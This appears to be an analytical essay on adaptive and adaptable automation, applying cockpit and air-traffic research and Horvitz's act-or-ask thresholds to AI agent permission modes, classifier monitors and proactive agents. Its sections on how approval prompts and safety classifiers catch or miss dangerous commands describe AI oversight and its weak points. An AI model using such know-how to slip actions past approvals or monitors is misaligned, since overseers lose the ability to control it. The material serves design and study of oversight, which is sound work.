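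Operators are probably also more likely to accept event triggers than workload triggers. Inagaki and Sheridan suggested that operators may accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but resist one that stops them doing what they want. Auto GCAS fits the first description. A workload trigger may take a task from someone who is coping and wants to keep it. The controllers in Madrid found CODA's choices logical, but a week of trials with four people can't show how a whole workforce would react to wearing electrodes every day.

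Event triggers also have benefits that buyers can measure. According to Air Combat Command, the study that won approval for Auto GCAS estimated that every dollar spent on it would save $65 worth of aircraft. CODA's trial found no measurable improvement in cost efficiency or in the amount of traffic handled. Even if a system like CODA prevents overload, its developers will find it harder to prove what that is worth.

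## What does this research imply for AI that adjusts how much it does?

Most adaptive systems in use today respond to events that a designer could define in advance. Some AI products do too, while others have to guess what a person wants. An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses software tools, such as a web browser, to do a task. Its makers have to decide what it may do alone, when it should ask and who can change those settings.

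### Who makes the switch in current products?

Permission settings in coding agents are adaptable automation. Claude Code, from the US company Anthropic, writes and runs software on a user's computer. By default, it asked for approval before running a command or changing a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The user could change this by choosing another mode or writing a rule that allowed certain commands. Codex, a similar agent from OpenAI, also lets users choose. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a setting that sends riskier actions to a second agent for approval instead of to the user.

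Claude Code also includes a small amount of adaptive automation. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on most individual and team plans have started in "auto mode" since August. In this mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks any that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

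The system makes that switch when it runs into difficulty, rather than when the user does. This resembles the reactor control system that returns to manual after a disturbance. The user gets the work back at an awkward moment, although a coding task can usually wait while she finds out what went wrong.

OpenAI's Dots are personal agents that keep working after the user closes the chat. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it can do on its own. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that a dot can suggest or complete the next step of a job and asks for approval before sensitive actions.

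OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from December 2026, gives the example of a television that drops in price by $300 a few weeks after a user buys it. The dot detects the drop, checks whether the shop matches prices and starts a refund request once the user approves. The user never asked for this job, so the system decided that there was work to do. That makes Dots adaptive, but only within limits the user has set, much as a commander's rules limit the Aegis combat system.

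These and other features differ in who makes the switch and what prompts it:

| Feature | Who makes the switch | Trigger | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's permission modes | User | Her own choice | Which actions need approval |
| Claude Code's return to manual approval | System | Three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session | User approves actions again |
| Watch mode in ChatGPT agent | System | Certain websites | User has to supervise |
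| Automations from connected apps | System, under the user's instructions | An event in an app | A task starts |
| Dots | System, within the user's limits | Events, and guesses about what would help | A task starts, or the dot proposes one |
| Message predictions in Codex | User, after a suggestion | The end of the agent's reply | Who drafts the next message |

OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* describes the watch mode, and the release notes describe the automations and the predictions. None of their triggers depends on how busy the user is. The release notes also describe a feature that lets ChatGPT choose between text, diagrams and small interactive tools for its answer, but this isn't a switch because it changes only the display.

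The person who sets the level of automation may not be the one who works with it. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* says that the agents the company sells to organisations need human approval by default for actions that change data, but that an agent's author can change this. An administrator can also fix Claude Code's default mode for a whole company. An employee may therefore have no control over the settings of an agent described as adaptable. The experiments on operator control don't cover this case, because their participants either controlled the automation themselves or had no one to ask.

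The argument for unprompted help has changed too. Rouse thought the aid should start itself because an overloaded operator would be too busy to ask. In *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, Simo, an OpenAI executive, argues instead that people have to understand what a chat assistant can do before they can ask for it. Simo wants assistants that work out a person's goals and help without waiting for a prompt. Such help could be useful to someone with plenty of time, but experiments on overloaded operators are not evidence that it is.

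### When should software act without being asked?

Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, proposed a rule for this in his 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. He had worked on LookOut, an assistant that read a person's email and decided whether to help schedule a meeting. He complained that software agents guessed badly at people's goals, gave too little weight to the downsides of acting, and acted at the wrong times.

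Horvitz gave a value between 0 and 1 to each of four outcomes. With invented values, they might look like this for a program that can open the calendar and fill in a meeting:

| | User wants the meeting | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Program acts | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Program does nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |

If the user wants the meeting, acting improves the outcome by 0.6. If she doesn't, acting makes it worse by 0.4. Multiplying by ten gives a gain from acting rightly of B = 6 and a cost of acting needlessly of C = 4. If p is the probability that she wants the meeting, then

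expected gain from acting = p × B − (1 − p) × C

This is positive when

p > C ÷ (C + B) = 4 ÷ (4 + 6) = 0.4

So the program should act if it estimates more than a 40 percent chance of being right. The threshold is below 50 percent because, in this example, a missed meeting is worse than a needless calendar entry.

The program can also ask. Suppose that a question costs the user k = 1 in time and attention, whatever her answer, and that she always answers correctly. Asking then produces the gain B when she wants the meeting and avoids the cost C when she doesn't. It beats silence when

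p > k ÷ B = 1 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.17

and acting beats asking when

p > 1 − (k ÷ C) = 1 − (1 ÷ 4) = 0.75

The single threshold of 0.4 has become two, so the program should do nothing below 0.17, ask between 0.17 and 0.75, and act above 0.75. A patent Horvitz filed in April 1999 likewise covers both automatic actions and suggested ones that wait for approval.

The thresholds move a good deal when the costs change:

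| Situation | B | C | k | Stay silent | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in a meeting | 6 | 4 | 1 | Below 0.17 | 0.17–0.75 | Above 0.75 |
| Draft a reply she can ignore | 6 | 1 | 1 | Below 0.14 | Never | Above 0.14 |
| Buy something she can't return | 6 | 50 | 1 | Below 0.17 | 0.17–0.98 | Above 0.98 |
| Fill in a meeting while she is busy | 6 | 4 | 2 | Below 0.33 | 0.33–0.50 | Above 0.50 |

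The purchase example shows why a product might ask before every sensitive action. A fixed list of such actions is based on how serious a mistake would be, not how likely it is. But when a mistake would be very serious, a product following the full rule would nearly always ask too.

The last row is relevant to Rouse's argument. When questions become more disruptive, the program should ask less, both by acting more and by staying silent more. But a busy user is also less likely to notice a wrong action, which raises C. If C doubled to 8, the program should again act only above 0.75. The rule therefore doesn't show whether busy people should get more unrequested help, because that depends on how much harder it is for them to catch a mistake.

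The mathematics is sound, but its results depend on the estimates put into it. LookOut had to estimate the probability of one goal, scheduling a meeting, from one message. A dot that looks for ways to help has to consider many possible goals, and a wrong guess does a different amount of harm for each. A program that assigns 80 percent probability to guesses that are right only half the time will act far too often.

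### Do people answer carefully when software asks?

The two thresholds assume that the user's answer is correct, but data from Claude Code suggest that the answer is often a weak check. Anthropic reports that users approve 97 percent of permission requests. That could be reasonable if nearly all the requests are harmless, so the company also ran an experiment.

A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The classifier behind auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

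Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Habit is a likely explanation, although the people who got through 50 requests may have been clicking faster from the start. The testers also had no work of their own to lose, so users may be more careful on real projects. Anthropic sells the product that did better than the testers, but the gap is too large to dismiss for that reason.

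Asking is less useful when the user answers poorly. If she catches only 13.6 percent of unwanted actions, asking about the meeting prevents at most 0.136 × 4 ≈ 0.5 units of harm but adds 1, so the program would do better to act or stay silent, depending on p. Asking is worthwhile again if the user checks properly, so a designer should make the program ask rarely enough that she does.

The kind of approval a program asks for probably matters too. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual requests, so they don't approve everything automatically. The difference doesn't prove that people judge plans better, because there may be more wrong with a plan, and users may reject one as a way of revising it. Approving a plan is also closer to calling a play in Miller and Parasuraman's delegation interface than to approving each step.

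### How do permissions change with experience?

Operators who can change the level of automation tend to choose a setting and leave it. Many users of coding agents seem to do the same. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of people using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule allowing some commands without approval, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of the rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests turned off.

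People also grant more freedom as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with older accounts were more likely to let the agent run without manual approval. They also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. Because users at the time had to approve every action by default, some of the change may reflect people adjusting the product to suit their preferences.

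Experienced users may interrupt the agent more because they have replaced approval with closer supervision, but there are other possible explanations. A user who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing, while one who has turned off the requests has to interrupt it, so interruptions could rise even if people watched less closely. Experienced users may also attempt harder work, and those who disliked the agent may have given up before gaining much experience. A study that followed the same people over time, on similar tasks, would separate these explanations better.

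The agent hands some decisions back to the user. As tasks become more complex, it pauses to ask questions more often than people interrupt it, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. This feature is adaptive because the machine's own uncertainty triggers it. It can help only with problems the agent recognises, so the user still has to notice when the agent is confidently wrong.

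Users mostly change the settings to give the AI more freedom, and then leave them there. None of this shows users raising and lowering the level of automation as their workload changes, which was the original purpose of adaptable automation.

### Brain signals and a language model

*AdaptiveCoPilot* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to combining the older research with current AI. It tested its system on eight licensed pilots in a virtual-reality cockpit. Each pilot worked through a nine-part preflight checklist for a Black Hawk helicopter under three conditions: with the checklist alone, with randomly chosen cues, and with cues that the system adapted to the pilot.

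Software used readings from near-infrared sensors on the forehead to classify the pilot's working memory, attention and perception separately as underloaded, overloaded or optimal. A language model received the last ten seconds of these results, along with the pilot's current task and where the pilot was looking. It then selected a ghostly hand that pointed to the right control, a spoken instruction, a text window or some combination of these, and set the level of detail.

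The model followed 28 strategies the team had written. An overloaded pilot was supposed to get brief, mostly visual cues, and an underloaded pilot more detail in several forms. In both conditions with cues, help appeared if the pilot had not begun the next action within 10 seconds of the last correct one. Brain signals therefore affected the kind of help but not its timing. The pilot still performed every step, so the system changed the information the pilot received and not the level of automation.

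Converted from the regression results in the paper, the differences were:

| Outcome | Adaptive cues compared with the checklist alone | Adaptive cues compared with random cues |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of optimal working-memory load | 2.0 times as high | 4.0 times as high |
| Odds of optimal attention load | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Odds of optimal perception load | 4.1 times as high | 0.7 times as high |
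| Errors | 1.6 times as many | No significant difference |
| Time to finish | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The system seems to have improved the brain measure of working memory, but the pilots made more errors with it than with the checklist alone (p = 0.02). Wen and colleagues suggest that the pilots became complacent and relied on the cues. They also write in the abstract and conclusion that the system made completion faster, but their tests don't support this.

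Random cues did better than adaptive ones on perception. The team described the language model as "consistently confused" about the difference between attention and perception problems and about what to do for each. Adding a language model to a sensor thus introduced another source of error between estimating the pilot's state and choosing a response.

Even the working-memory result is less certain than its tiny p-value suggests. Some recordings from two of the eight pilots were unusable. The classifiers updated ten times a second, using overlapping ten-second windows, so neighbouring readings were nearly the same. If the analysis treated each reading as a separate observation, as its very small standard errors suggest, it overstated the evidence. Because the same brain signals guided the help and measured its success, the pilots' errors are a more independent test.

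Pilots liked the system, especially for telling them the next step without unnecessary detail. Two Black Hawk experts thought it would suit training but said experienced pilots wouldn't use it in regular operations. In this experiment, being comfortable didn't mean doing the task correctly, which is a reason not to judge an assistant by satisfaction alone.

### Which conclusions carry over?

The finding that managing automation takes effort applies fairly well to AI, and AI products provide direct evidence of it. Users write broad rules and turn off permission requests, as one would expect if the requests are a burden. The tester experiment also shows that asking too often can make the answers nearly useless. This doesn't show that people should have less control, because a user can also exercise control by approving a plan or setting limits beforehand.

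The advice to let people approve a switch rests more on analogy. Army aviators understood the situation better when handoffs were voluntary, but they were choosing among four familiar tasks in a ten-minute session. A programmer who repeatedly clicks "approve" on an AI agent's commands is doing something rather different. With an agent, the closest equivalent of a voluntary handoff is probably a person's choice to delegate a whole job, so the aviators' results apply better to that choice than to approving each command.

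**Timing.** The case for well-timed help comes mostly from urgent work. An agent that writes a report overnight can wait an hour for its user to answer a question without much harm, which weakens Rouse's argument for letting the machine decide. But a system that goes ahead unless its operator refuses makes sense only if she has a chance to see the notice. A personal agent's user may be asleep, so the agent shouldn't treat silence as consent for anything expensive.

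**The user's state.** An assistant without sensors would have to infer from text and behaviour whether a person is confused, tired or short of skill. As with any detector, most of its alerts could be false if the state is rare. Text can also mislead because the user may not have written it. Codex now suggests the user's next message, which she can accept by pressing a key, and a message accepted this way is weak evidence of what she knows. The multi-drone experiments had the same problem when their performance scores measured the operator and the automation together. An assistant that reduces its help because a user's messages look expert may be responding to its own writing. This is an inference from the older work, but a developer could test it by checking whether the estimates of skill change when people write without suggestions.

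**Open-ended tasks.** Performance triggers are hard to transfer to open-ended tasks. The designer of a drone simulator knows how long an operator should take to click on a red aircraft, but there is no such standard for planning a holiday or reorganising a company's accounts, and often no agreed moment at which the user has failed. A dot could also respond to an unexpected bill in hundreds of ways, whereas a pilot below V1 has two options. Event triggers transfer more easily, as the automations in connected apps show, because the user can name the event that should start the work.

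**Taking work back.** Someone who takes a task back has to catch up on what the machine has done, and agents now work alone for long stretches. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, a summary of the company's autonomy study, reports that the longest stretches of work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. A user who takes over after 45 minutes may have to understand dozens of changes to a program. By analogy, taking work back should take much longer than it did in the cockpit experiments, but their figures, which are in seconds, can't be used to estimate how long.

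The experiments on adaptive menus may fit some AI features better than they fit aircraft. A predicted message in Codex is like a suggested menu item, since the user sees it at once, can ignore it and has to send it herself. For this kind of help, the menu results suggest that accuracy matters more than predictability. They are much weaker evidence about an agent that works in the background. If it cancels the wrong subscription, the user may not find out until the service stops.

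Some of the older experiments used professional pilots or gave people hours of training. Someone can start a dot with no training, and the software may change before she has learned how it behaves. These experiments could therefore make personal agents look easier to manage than they are. But an untrained user can give instructions in ordinary language, which may remove much of the effort that clumsy controls caused. The cockpit studies can't show which effect is larger.

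### Who chooses the threshold?

Horvitz's rule weighs the costs and benefits to the user, but the company that makes the assistant sets the defaults. Suppose it gains g each time the software acts and counts that gain along with the user's. The threshold falls to

(C − g) ÷ (C + B)

With C = 4, B = 6 and g = 1, the software would act when the probability is above 0.3 instead of 0.4. At a probability of 0.35, acting would, on average, leave the user worse off and the company better off. A navy that buys a system for its own ships has much less reason to set the threshold too low, because it suffers the effects of unnecessary switches.

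The companies' incentives are mixed. Message predictions in Codex are on by default. Generating them is free during the trial, but any message the user sends counts towards her usage limits and billing. Under a flat subscription, however, more activity can cost the company money. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited the first release of Dots partly because Dots needed so much computing power, and widened it after making them more efficient. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) describes OpenAI's efforts to win users from Meta's agent, Muse, and a company competing for users may want its agent to look busy.

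These are reasons to check the defaults, but they don't show that a company has set them against its users' interests. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions, and it reports that teams using auto mode complete about 25 percent more code changes. Teams that adopt it early may be more productive anyway, so the figure doesn't show how much auto mode contributed. A useful check would be to randomly give some users an agent that asks more often, then count a week later how many of each agent's unrequested actions people have kept, undone or complained about.
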